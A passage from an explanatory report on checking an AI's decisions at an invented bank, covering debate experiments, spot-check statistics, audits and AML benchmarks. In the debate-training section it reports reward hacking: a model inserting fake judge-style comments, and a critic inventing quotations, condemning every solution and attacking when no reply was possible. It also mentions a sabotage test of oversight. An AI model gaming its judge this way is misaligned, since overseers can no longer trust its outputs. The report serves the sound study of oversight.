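The second condition is harder to establish than the first. Even in the successful Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.875 to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is probably due to question difficulty, since the critic gets the harder questions wrong. But the revised paper suggests that much of debate's benefit comes from a good critic and a judge who accepts its opinion without really checking it, despite instructions to do so. A judge can write out its verification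 and still be swayed by the critic's conclusion.

These conditions explain the results of five pairs of models but are not yet a general rule. The critic and the judge always came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14 points to about 7.

### Human judges and AI judges

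People may judge debates differently from AI models. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested both in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), with 507 human participants across five experiments. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

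Accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the change after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, was not statistically significant. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, which makes this contrast less clear. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for 57.6% is roughly 47% to 67%, and the final difference between the groups could be due to chance.

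Combining several people's verdicts did better. When groups voted after reading a debate, with more weight for confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding added nothing. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of the verdicts people gave after reading a debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A bank could have several reviewers judge a debate separately and send uncertain cases to a specialist.

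When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop may be due to chance. A bank that plans to save money by using a cheap model to judge its debates should therefore test that model first.

Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem, and seven judges were no more accurate than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

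These results concern factual claims in ordinary language, so participants could draw on general knowledge and common sense. Those would help much less with a list of account numbers. Participants also had no records to open, so the experiment could not test whether people check an objection when they can.

### Cooperation and panels of similar models

Debaters who must defend a fixed position may confuse the judge more than they help. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let two models change their answers instead. The models looked for the crux, the specific point behind their disagreement, and then each either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The test used 620 difficult exam questions on which the models had disagreed and one was right. Weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate.

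The judges rarely had to choose between answers, because the models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions and the judge then almost always accepted their answer. When both models had settled on a wrong answer, nobody corrected it. Always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the cooperative method. Showing the judge two separate arguments, with no conversation between the models, gave 57.0% accuracy, which also beat debate. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than cooperation.

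The models' initial disagreements show the bank which of the 9,500 closures deserve attention. If the models exchange messages until they agree, a reviewer may see only a confident joint statement. The bank should record each model's first verdict before the exchange starts.

More discussion also does little when the participants are copies of the same model. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat the roles of skeptic, advocate and subject expert. The copies read a claim and its evidence, discussed them for two rounds and voted on whether the evidence supported the claim. The panel was reliably better than a single smaller model on two of six collections of claims, reliably worse on one, and not clearly different on three. This comparison mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of using a different model. When Ji compared the panel with a stronger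 single model, the largest gain, 8.5 points, became a small loss.

The second round mostly repeated the first. In a separate test, the panel got 49 of 120 claims wrong however Ji worded the roles. On one collection, when the panel's verdict differed from the single model's, the panel was right only 29.6% of the time. These results are another reason for the bank to add different kinds of checks instead of more votes.

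### Training models with debate

The experiments so far used debate to decide individual questions, but developers can also use it to train the system that makes the decisions. Developers often train a model with scores from an AI judge. The model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task (reward hacking).

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's scores rose while its answers got worse. It soon learned tricks such as inserting comments written to look like the judge's, which it did in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete.

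With debate, the same model also learned to criticize solutions, and it received more reward when the judge rejected them. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, and it did not collapse afterward. This stability matters more than the two extra points because developers who lack ground truth cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

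In early trials, the critic also learned to write longer and longer objections, which won almost every time because the judge favored long answers. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because it was still rewarded when the judge rejected them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the first model reply helped in that case, unlike in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

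*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar problem. With a small Llama model as the judge, debate training produced better answers than consultancy did, but the judge rejected more and more correct answers even as the answers improved. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer respond.

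A developer who only wants a better model might accept this, but a critic that objects to all 9,500 closures can't help a bank decide which ones to reopen. The bank should therefore ask whether the vendor trained its critic to win debates, and measure how often the critic objects to correct closures.

### How far this carries to structured data

No published experiment appears to test debate on transaction graphs, network logs, the properties of molecules or supply chains with a judge weaker than the debaters. The nearest work on molecules is *Debate, Not Voting* (2026), in which several AI models convert a drawing of a molecule into a written formula. Another model settles their disagreements using chemistry software, which can redraw a proposed molecule for comparison with the original drawing. On 1,000 molecules, this method did better than every practical rule for picking one of the models'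 answers. But the study did not test a weak or human judge, and its task was to read a drawing rather than to work out how the molecule behaves.

The closest example for computer networks is the redesigned alert system from Tsegai and colleagues, in which models challenge each proposed decision. Their experiment did not test whether a weaker judge could oversee stronger models.

The best evidence comes from code, since Elasky and colleagues used real programming problems. But their programs were short and had precise requirements, and a judge could test an objection by following one input through the program. In a large codebase, the judge might have to trace an objection through many files.

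The reviewer of a transfer graph cannot read all 10,000 transfers, as in the experiments with hidden stories, and may misunderstand the ones the debaters show, as in the experiments with visible problems. Debate is likely to help with payment loops, because an objection that names four transfers is as easy to check as a failing input. An objection that the customer's payments "don't look like a bakery's" is much harder to check, and nobody has measured how reviewers respond to it.

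Debate should work about as well for supply-chain documents as for transfers when the objection is that two documents contradict each other, but not when the documents are forged and consistent. In a dispute about whether a molecule binds, a judge without a laboratory would have to choose the more convincing debater, which is how the judges in the failed experiments went wrong.

Theory does not fill these gaps, because its formal guarantees apply only to debates with strict rules for splitting claims and choosing which part to examine. Most of the experiments instead used free-form debate, in which models may write anything to persuade the judge. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format.

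Errors are also far more common in the experiments than at the bank. The proposers in the code and puzzle tasks were wrong 22% to 45% of the time, while 0.6% of the bank's closures are wrong. Suppose debate leads reviewers to reject 80% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. If 40% of decisions were wrong, 84% of the rejections would be justified. At the bank, reviewers would reject 48 wrong closures and 944 right ones, so only about one rejection in 21 would be justified.

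### A pilot before relying on debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both of their conditions on a small set of cases with known answers before using debate. The bank could do this with 240 closed alerts, half of them wrongly closed:

1. **Test the critic alone.** It examines every alert and says whether the closure was right, before any reviewer sees its opinion.
2. **Test the reviewers without it.** They judge a random half of the alerts from the records and the AI's decision.
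3. **Add one critique.** They judge the other half with the critic's message as well, and have the same time per alert.
4. **Plant false objections.** The bank attaches convincing but mistaken objections to 40 of the correct closures in the second half.
5. **Record what reviewers check.** The software logs whether they open the transfers that the critic cites, and they write down what those transfers show.

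At ten minutes per alert, this takes reviewers 40 hours. Some of the wrong closures should involve problems other than loops, because a critic that is good at finding loops may miss other problems.

The first comparison is between the critic and the unaided reviewers. Suppose, as before, that reviewers catch 25% of wrong closures and mistakenly object to 2% of right ones, while the critic catches 70% and mistakenly objects to 5%. Averaging the share of wrong closures caught and the share of right ones accepted gives 61.5% for the reviewers and 82.5% for the critic, so the critic could help the reviewers. If the two scores were about equal, the bank could skip further comparisons and look for a better critic.

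The planted objections show whether reviewers add anything to the critic's opinion. As calculated earlier, this critic would object to 514 of the bank's closed alerts, 42 of them wrongly closed. Reviewers who always agreed with the critic would reopen all 514. Reviewers who confirmed 80% of the justified objections and dismissed 90% of the mistaken ones would reopen about 81, 34 of them wrongly closed. Forty planted objections give only a rough estimate. If reviewers accept ten, their true acceptance rate could be from about 14% to 40%, but that is precise enough to identify reviewers who accept nearly everything.

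As in any test of a critic, the bank should separately count the wrong closures that the critic approved. It can then weigh any drop in the catch rate for those closures against the errors the critic finds.

A reply from the AI that closed the alert is worth testing only if one critique helps. The reply could be useful when it points to a record the critic overlooked, such as a loan agreement that explains a loop of transfers. If reviewers accept false objections about as often as true ones, the bank should require them to open the cited transfers before giving a verdict, then rerun the pilot with new alerts.

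## Spot-checking: how many decisions to re-examine, and which

Whatever methods the bank adopts, people will never look at most of its 9,500 closed alerts. In a spot check, the bank fully re-examines a sample of the AI's decisions to estimate how many of the others are wrong. Random checks can also verify the judgments inside a single decision, but this section is about sampling whole decisions.

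### The procedure

1. **Fix the decisions.** At the end of the month, the bank stores all 9,500 closures and the records behind them where the AI and the team that runs it cannot change them.
2. **Draw the sample afterwards, at random.** If the team knew in advance which alerts people would check, it could have the AI take more care with those.
3. **Re-examine each case in full, without the AI's verdict.** Investigators get the original records and enough time to request more. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the form that people used to label items displayed an AI judge's verdict, and the paper warns that this pulls labels toward the verdict. As in ordinary review, the queue should also include some escalated alerts.
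4. **Estimate the error rate.** The estimate has to allow for mistakes by the investigators and for how the bank chose the cases.
5. **Act on a threshold set in advance.** For example, the bank might commit to sending every alert of a certain type to human investigators if its error rate appears to exceed 1%. Managers who set the threshold after seeing the result can always choose one that the AI has met.

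The bank also has to define an error. Since ground truth is scarce, it could count a closure as wrong if a full investigation would have led to a suspicious activity report.

### How many decisions to check

Suppose 1% of the 9,500 closures, or 95, are wrong. Each randomly chosen closure then has a 99% chance of being right, so the chance that all 299 in a sample are right is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong closure. Spot checks like this measure errors well but correct few of them, because the sample will contain only about three wrong closures on average and the other 92 or so will stay closed.

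The same calculation shows what a clean sample proves. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who report operations without complications. The rule works for samples of more than about 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above 3%.

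Finding a few errors loosens the limit:

| Wrong closures found in 299 checks | Best estimate | Upper limit (95% confidence) | Wrong closures at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 95 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 150 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 200 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 245 |

At the invented bank's true error rate of 0.6%, a sample of 299 would contain about two wrong closures, and 15% of such samples would contain none. If the bank accepted the AI's work only when the sample had no errors, it would reject the work in 85% of months, even though the AI's error rate is below 1%. To distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, with a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, the bank would need about 3,100 checks and a threshold of 22 errors. It could spread these checks over ten months if the AI does not change during that time.

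At four hours per alert, 299 checks take about 1,200 hours a month, the work of seven or eight people. A drug company that pays $2,000 to make and test each compound would spend about $600,000 to check 299 of the molecules its AI rejected.

### When reviewers miss errors

These numbers assume that investigators recognize every wrong closure they examine. Suppose tests with known answers show that their catch rate is only 50%. If 1% of closures are wrong, each check then has a 0.5% chance of exposing an error, and the bank needs 598 checks instead of 299 for a 95% chance of finding one. With a catch rate of 25%, it needs 1,197. The rule of three becomes

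upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × catch rate)

so 299 clean checks by these investigators show only that the error rate is below about 2%.

The bank could instead have two investigators examine each alert. If they worked independently, they would catch 75% of wrong closures between them, and 398 alerts would be enough. But that takes 796 examinations, and the bank could find out whether errors exist with fewer by checking more alerts once each.

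### When reviewers also object wrongly

Investigators also object to some closures that were right. Suppose they examine 1,000 closures and object to 30, or 3%. In tests, they caught 50% of wrong closures and objected to 2% of right ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, uses these figures to work back to the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form:

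true rate = (share flagged − false-objection rate) / (catch rate − false-objection rate)

Here that is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or about 2.1%. To check, 21 wrong closures would produce about 10 justified objections, and 979 right closures would produce about 20 mistaken objections, for a total of 30.

The uncorrected estimate of 3% was too high, but uncorrected estimates can also be too low. With these investigators, the share flagged overstates the error rate when fewer than about 3.8% of closures are wrong and understates it when more are.

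The corrected figure is much less certain than it looks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the reviewer's measured error rates. The method was designed for AI judges but applies equally to people. If the bank had tested its investigators on 60 wrong closures and 200 right ones, the interval would run from zero to about 6.5%.

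About three quarters of this uncertainty comes from the false-objection rate, because nearly all closures are right and so a small increase in that rate adds many objections. If the bank only wants to make this estimate precise, it should test its investigators on about 13 right closures for every wrong one, by Lee and colleagues' formula. The best mix for measuring the catch rate is very different.

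A simpler solution is to have a senior investigator settle all 30 objections. If the investigator confirms 10 errors, and all 10 are real, the bank can divide the rate of confirmed errors by the catch rate to get an estimate of 2%, with a margin of about 1.3 percentage points. The senior investigator may dismiss some real errors, so the catch rate has to be the share of real errors that are both flagged in the first review and confirmed in the second.

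The correction fails when the reviewer is too inaccurate or is tested on too few cases. If investigators had objected to only 1.5% of closures, the bank's formula would have given an error rate of −1%. In one part of *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates fell below zero because the judge's false-positive rate was measured on only three labeled items. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), an automatic quality gate for a food-ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations, while people who read them confirmed 23 defects. No formula can recover the true rate from zero flags. The AI judge behind the gate often described defects in its notes, but nobody had connected the notes to the gate.

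*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking J, the catch rate minus the false-objection rate, before trusting any correction. The variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/J², so if the catch rate fell from 50% to 25%, the variance of the bank's estimate would more than quadruple.

Fiedler also warns against reusing a reviewer's error rates for a different AI system. On biology questions, one AI judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Applying the same correction to both models made the better one look clearly worse. If the bank changes vendors, the new AI's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the bank has to measure its investigators' catch rate again.

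### Choosing which decisions to check

A simple random sample spends most of its checks on closures that are almost certainly right. Stratified sampling divides the closures into groups and samples some groups more heavily. Suppose the bank sorts its closures by the AI's own risk score and checks 200 from each group:

| Risk score | Closures | Actually wrong | Checked | Errors found | Each stands for | Estimated errors |
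|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 30 | 200 | 12 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 20 | 200 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Low | 7,000 | 10 | 200 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 9,500 | 60 | 600 | 14 | | 50 |

The bank has found 14 errors, compared with about four that it would expect from 600 checks spread evenly. But it cannot conclude that 14/600, or 2.3%, of all closures are wrong, because it checked the riskiest group far more often. It has to give each error a weight equal to one divided by the chance that the bank would select that closure:

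estimated number of wrong closures = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the errors found

A closure in the high-risk group had a 200/500 chance of selection, so each error found there counts as 2.5 errors. The same formula works if every alert has its own chance of selection, such as one that rises with the amount of money involved.

Risk-weighted sampling is much better for finding errors than for counting them, and the table shows how its estimate of the total can mislead. Finding one error among the low-risk closures would have raised the estimate from 50 to 85. The standard error is about 24 wrong closures, only a little better than the 30 from a simple random sample of the same size.

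Sampling by the AI's scores also relies on the AI's assessment of its own work. If the AI completely misunderstands a type of laundering, it will give those alerts low scores and the bank will rarely check them. Every closure needs some chance of selection, because weighting the sample can't correct for closures that could never be selected.

### Sampling below the alert threshold

Checking closed alerts cannot reveal laundering that never raised an alert. The monitoring software has its own threshold for raising alerts, so customers just below it never reach the AI. In below-threshold sampling, investigators examine some of these customers to decide whether the threshold is too high.

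This kind of sampling found missed suspicious activity at U.S. Bank, but the bank ignored the results. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, describes how the bank capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software and tested samples from just below the caps. In November 2011, bank staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to examine more alerts, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012.

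The caps let the bank keep a small staff of about 30 investigators. When the bank later reexamined part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million. The caps and other failures had caused the delays. FinCEN also penalized a bank official whose subordinates and regulators had warned him that capping alerts was dangerous.

The results might have been harder to ignore under a rule set in advance, such as one requiring the bank to lower its alert threshold whenever more than 10% of the sample led to a report. The people who run the monitoring should not be able to cancel the test. U.S. Bank also had the employee who managed its monitoring software prepare the software's validation, although its regulator had asked for an independent one.

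The 50% figure applies only to transactions just below the caps. Applying it to all of the bank's unflagged transactions would greatly overestimate the number of missed cases. Conversely, a clean sample from just below the threshold reveals little about customers far below it, where a launderer who knows the rules would try to stay. The invented bank should therefore also check a small random sample of all customers without alerts.

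### Combining AI labels with human ones

Human checks are expensive, so the bank might have a second AI label every closure as right or wrong. It would still need some human labels. In each application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), a confidence interval that treated AI predictions as true missed the correct value. The paper's method uses a small set of human labels to measure how far off the AI labels are, then corrects for the error.

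Suppose investigators examine 1,000 randomly chosen closures and find seven wrong (0.70%). The second AI labels six of the same 1,000 as wrong (0.60%), so it is 0.10 points too low. Among the other 8,500 closures, it labels 47 as wrong (0.55%). Adding the 0.10 points gives an estimate of 0.65%. The general formula, as given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), is

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (AI rate in the rest − AI rate in the sample)

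where λ (lambda) sets how much weight the AI labels get. With λ = 1, the formula repeats the calculation above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the AI. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the AI labels are biased.

The gain depends on how closely the AI labels match the human ones. Suppose the second AI catches 70% of wrong closures. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of correct ones, combining its labels with 1,000 human checks gives about as much precision as 2,000 human checks alone. But the critic in the earlier example wrongly flagged 5% of correct closures, raising 472 false alarms while catching 42 errors. With the best choice of λ, combining its labels with 1,000 human checks gives only about as much precision as 1,050 human checks alone. With λ = 1, the margin of error is nearly three times as wide as it would be without the AI labels.

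*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs, which reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the AI's predictions carry no information. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that adding more predictions can make results worse when the AI is accurate for some kinds of cases and poor for others. For example, the bank's second AI might label payment loops well and trade invoices badly.

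The method also requires human labels from a random sample of the decisions being checked. If the bank reused a test set in which half the closures were wrong, the estimate would be biased, as Lee and colleagues show. The Rogan-Gladen correction can use such a test set if the AI makes mistakes at the same rates on both sets of cases. But when errors are rare, the correction does better than a plain random sample with the same number of human checks only if the AI is very accurate. By Lee and colleagues' condition, if 1% of closures are wrong, an AI that is equally good at recognizing right and wrong ones must be correct more than 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tested seven AI judges on which of two chatbot answers people preferred. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though one was on an easier set of questions.

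Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If investigators miss half the wrong closures, prediction-powered inference will produce a precise estimate that is about half the true rate.

### Election audits

Spot checks have been most successful in elections. In a risk-limiting audit, officials hand-count a random sample of paper ballots to check the machine count. According to *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023), the audit guarantees that if the reported winner is wrong, the chance of approving the result is no higher than a limit chosen beforehand, such as 5%.

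How officials decide whether to continue an audit matters more than how many ballots they start with, according to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009). They may stop only when the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. Otherwise they must count more ballots, and eventually all of them if the evidence remains too weak. The election-security organization Verified Voting explains that Colorado's rules require this procedure.

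The number of ballots officials need to check depends on the margin of victory. Suppose a candidate wins by 10,000 votes out of a million. One misread ballot changes the margin by at most two votes, so the result can be wrong only if machines misread at least 5,000 ballots, or 0.5%. If officials can compare individual ballots with the machine's record of each, a random sample of 598 gives them at least a 95% chance of finding a misread ballot when the result is wrong. With a margin of 1,000 votes, they would need to check about 6,000 ballots.

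*Checking election outcome accuracy* (2009) points out that auditing a fixed percentage of ballots usually checks too many in easy victories and too few in close races. A bank that checks 3% of every type of alert makes a similar mistake. For a type with 400 closed alerts, that is 12 checks, and finding no errors would show only that the error rate is below about 22%.

By 2009, only four audits had met the definition of risk-limiting. By February 2026, 16 US states conducted them, some only as an option or a pilot, according to the Movement Advancement Project (2026). After Georgia's May 2026 primary, twenty members of the public rolled a ten-sided die to produce the number used to select the ballots (Homan, 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*). After the November midterms, Georgia hand-counted over a million ballots in 20 contests and found a 99.98% match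 with the reported results, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

The assurance that an audit would catch a wrong result comes from the mathematics, not from audits that confirmed correct results. It holds only if officials keep the paper ballots secure and complete.

The bank can copy the public dice rolls and the rule for enlarging the sample, but its problem is harder. Investigators may misjudge an alert even after four hours, whereas anyone can read a ballot in seconds. An election result also usually stands even if a few ballots are miscounted. The bank can use the same method to test a claim such as "fewer than 1% of closures are wrong" and reopen all the closures if the evidence is too weak, but no sample can show that every closure is right.

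### Factory audits

Clothing brands have long sent auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers, with poor results. Cornell University researchers found that about 45% of 40,458 factory audits were unreliable, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. In China and India, more than half of the audits relied on false or unreliable information. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) explains that suppliers have a strong incentive to pass, which leads some to deceive the auditors.

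The choice of auditor also affects the result. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits, comparing different audits of the same supplier. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Teams with more training reported more violations. These figures count only reported violations, so the share that auditors missed is unknown. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits.

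A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that better incentives can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal standard. Many plants paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of them.

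For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced these changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

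The bank should not let its AI vendor choose, carry out or pay for the spot checks. It can have other investigators repeat some of the checks without warning. It should also confirm important facts using sources other than the customer's own paperwork.

### Rare and costly errors

Losses can be large even when the error rate is low. Suppose 59 of the bank's 60 wrong closures each involve $20,000, and the last involves $50 million. That closure accounts for about 98% of the money, but a random sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including it. The estimated error rate would be almost the same whether or not that closure existed.

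The bank can reduce this risk by examining every closure above a certain amount, or by sampling cases at random with each case's chance of selection proportional to the money involved. If the closed alerts total $2 billion, a randomly chosen dollar has a 2.5% chance of belonging to the $50 million case. After 120 draws, the bank has a 95% chance of having selected that case, though investigators still have to recognize the problem.

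This works only when the bank can tell in advance which mistakes would be serious. A small payment that funds a terrorist attack looks like any other small payment. In a codebase, a one-line change might let an attacker into every customer's account. If an AI approves 10,000 changes and one contains such a flaw, checking 299 at random will miss it 97% of the time.

Criminals also adapt. If a launderer discovers that the AI always closes alerts with a certain pattern, they can reuse that pattern with much larger sums. A sample of last month's closures can therefore put an upper bound on the error rate for that month only.

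## Testing the oversight and keeping reviewers competent

A spot check estimates how many wrong closures remain but finds too few to show how they got through. To learn that, the bank has to test the AI, the search program, the critic and the reviewers together and measure how often a wrong decision gets past all of them.

Testing each part separately can make the whole system look safer than it is. In the earlier examples, the loop-searching program flags 25 of the bank's 60 wrong closures, the critic objects to 42 (70%), and reviewers confirm 80% of the critic's justified objections. If the critic and the program worked independently, reviewers would confirm about 20 of the 35 wrong closures the program missed, and 15 launderers would get through. But the critic probably also spots loops most easily. If its 42 justified objections include all 25 loops, it adds only 17 new cases. Reviewers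 confirm about 14 of those, so 21 launderers get through instead of 15.

A test of the whole system needs cases with known answers. The bank can plant errors, use cases from a benchmark, or wait until the correct answers are known.

### Planted errors

Airports plant errors routinely. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screeners whether they missed one.

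The bank should plant errors both in its raw payment records and directly in the review queue. Adding 40 invented laundering schemes to the payment records tests everything from the monitoring software onward. But even if every scheme raised an alert, the AI, at its usual rate, would escalate 28 and wrongly close 12, which is too few to measure how well reviewers catch wrong closures. Planting more wrong closures in the review queue makes up the shortfall.

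Planted errors can also show how many real errors nobody has found. Software engineers call this error seeding:

estimated real errors = real errors found / share of planted errors found

Suppose the bank plants 40 wrong closures in a month's files. Reviewers find 10 of them, or 25%, along with 15 real ones. If they caught the same share of the real errors, the files held 15 / 0.25 = 60 of them, and 45 remain. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 14% to 40%, so the files could have held about 37 to 106 real errors.

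The formula works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose they are easier, and reviewers find 20 of the 40 planted errors but still only 15 of the 60 real ones. The estimate falls to 30, and the bank believes it has missed 15 launderers when it has missed 45. The bank can reduce this problem by basing the planted errors on real schemes that went unnoticed for months.

Comparing the results of two checks that work differently gives a similar estimate without planting anything. Suppose reviewers find 15 wrong closures, the loop program finds 25, and six are on both lists. Reviewers have found six of the program's 25, or 24%, so their 15 are probably about 24% of all wrong closures, which gives a total of about 62. If both checks tend to find obvious loops, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

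Somebody outside the review team has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove those errors before the bank freezes an account or reports a customer. In programming, an automatic block should keep planted defects out of releases. Reviewers should know that the bank plants errors, but not where. University of Minnesota researchers submitted deliberately flawed changes to Linux without telling its maintainers, who barred the university from contributing in 2021.

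Ordinary planted errors do not show whether the oversight system would catch an AI that hides its mistakes on purpose. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to instruct an AI to subvert a laboratory's work, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and see whether the usual oversight detects it.

### Benchmarks with known answers

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a shared set of test cases with known answers. It contains correct and flawed solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. Experts recorded what was wrong with most of the flawed solutions, so testers can check whether people found the actual mistake. Some of the programming cases contain an argument that gives the right verdict on a program but identifies the wrong fault. The bank should likewise record in its own test cases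 which transfers make a closure wrong.

The closest benchmark to the bank's work is L1 AML Bench, which the company Bretton AI released in December 2026. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports how 14 leading models performed on its 79 money-laundering alerts. A model passed a case only if it correctly decided whether to escalate the alert and wrote an accurate, defensible record. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43%. On alerts with ten or more counterparties, the average pass rate was 13%.

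Across all attempts, the models made the same decision as human analysts 65% of the time, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and records. An attempt could fail even when the decision matched the analysts', so the best model does not necessarily miss 57% of launderers. Some disagreements may also have been the analysts' mistakes. Bretton sells AI services to banks, so it may benefit if general-purpose models look inadequate.

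The pattern of errors matters more to a reviewer than the ranking. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged innocent activity, and those misses would end up among a bank's closed alerts. For 11 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions came from bad judgment rather than wrong data. A reviewer who only confirmed the facts in the record would approve most of those wrong decisions. All 14 models failed the same 24 cases, so switching models would not have helped with those.

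The benchmark tested models without reviewers. The bank could test its oversight by giving its reviewers the records of failed cases and counting how many they approve.

Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AMLBench*, tested whether an AI agent can follow stolen money through a transaction graph. They used 24 real cryptocurrency cases with about five million transfers. The agent started with a few known transfers, looked up others, and submitted a list of those it considered part of the case. With GPT-6 Astra, an average of 81% of the transfers it submitted were right (precision), and it found 60% of the relevant ones (recall). The averages conceal very different results:

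| Case | Relevant transfers | Submitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 8% | 94% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94% | 1% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85% | 0.4% |

A reviewer who checked a sample of the Bybit list would find nearly every transfer correct and might well approve the list, even though the agent had stopped after looking at only about 2% of the relevant transfers and had missed 99% of the trail. Fu and colleagues suggest that the agent keep a list of branches it has not explored. If that list was long, a reviewer could tell without reading any transfers that the investigation was incomplete.

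Some failures had causes other than stopping early. In a case called BadgerDAO, the agent's searches returned all 189 relevant transfers but it submitted only one of them, so a log of its searches would have looked thorough even though its answer was incomplete.

The answers in this benchmark are also less certain than planted ones, because they come from two earlier studies that traced the money from public reports and known addresses. In one case, the agent saw 193 transfers labeled as relevant and left them out, but 192 of them had an amount of zero, so leaving those out may have been sensible.

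### Cryptocurrency tracing and the Bitcoin Fog trial

Sometimes the evidence needed to check a decision becomes available only years later. Investigators use software from companies such as Chainalysis to work out which service controls a cryptocurrency address, which is similar to an account number. If police later seize the service, its records can show which addresses it actually used.

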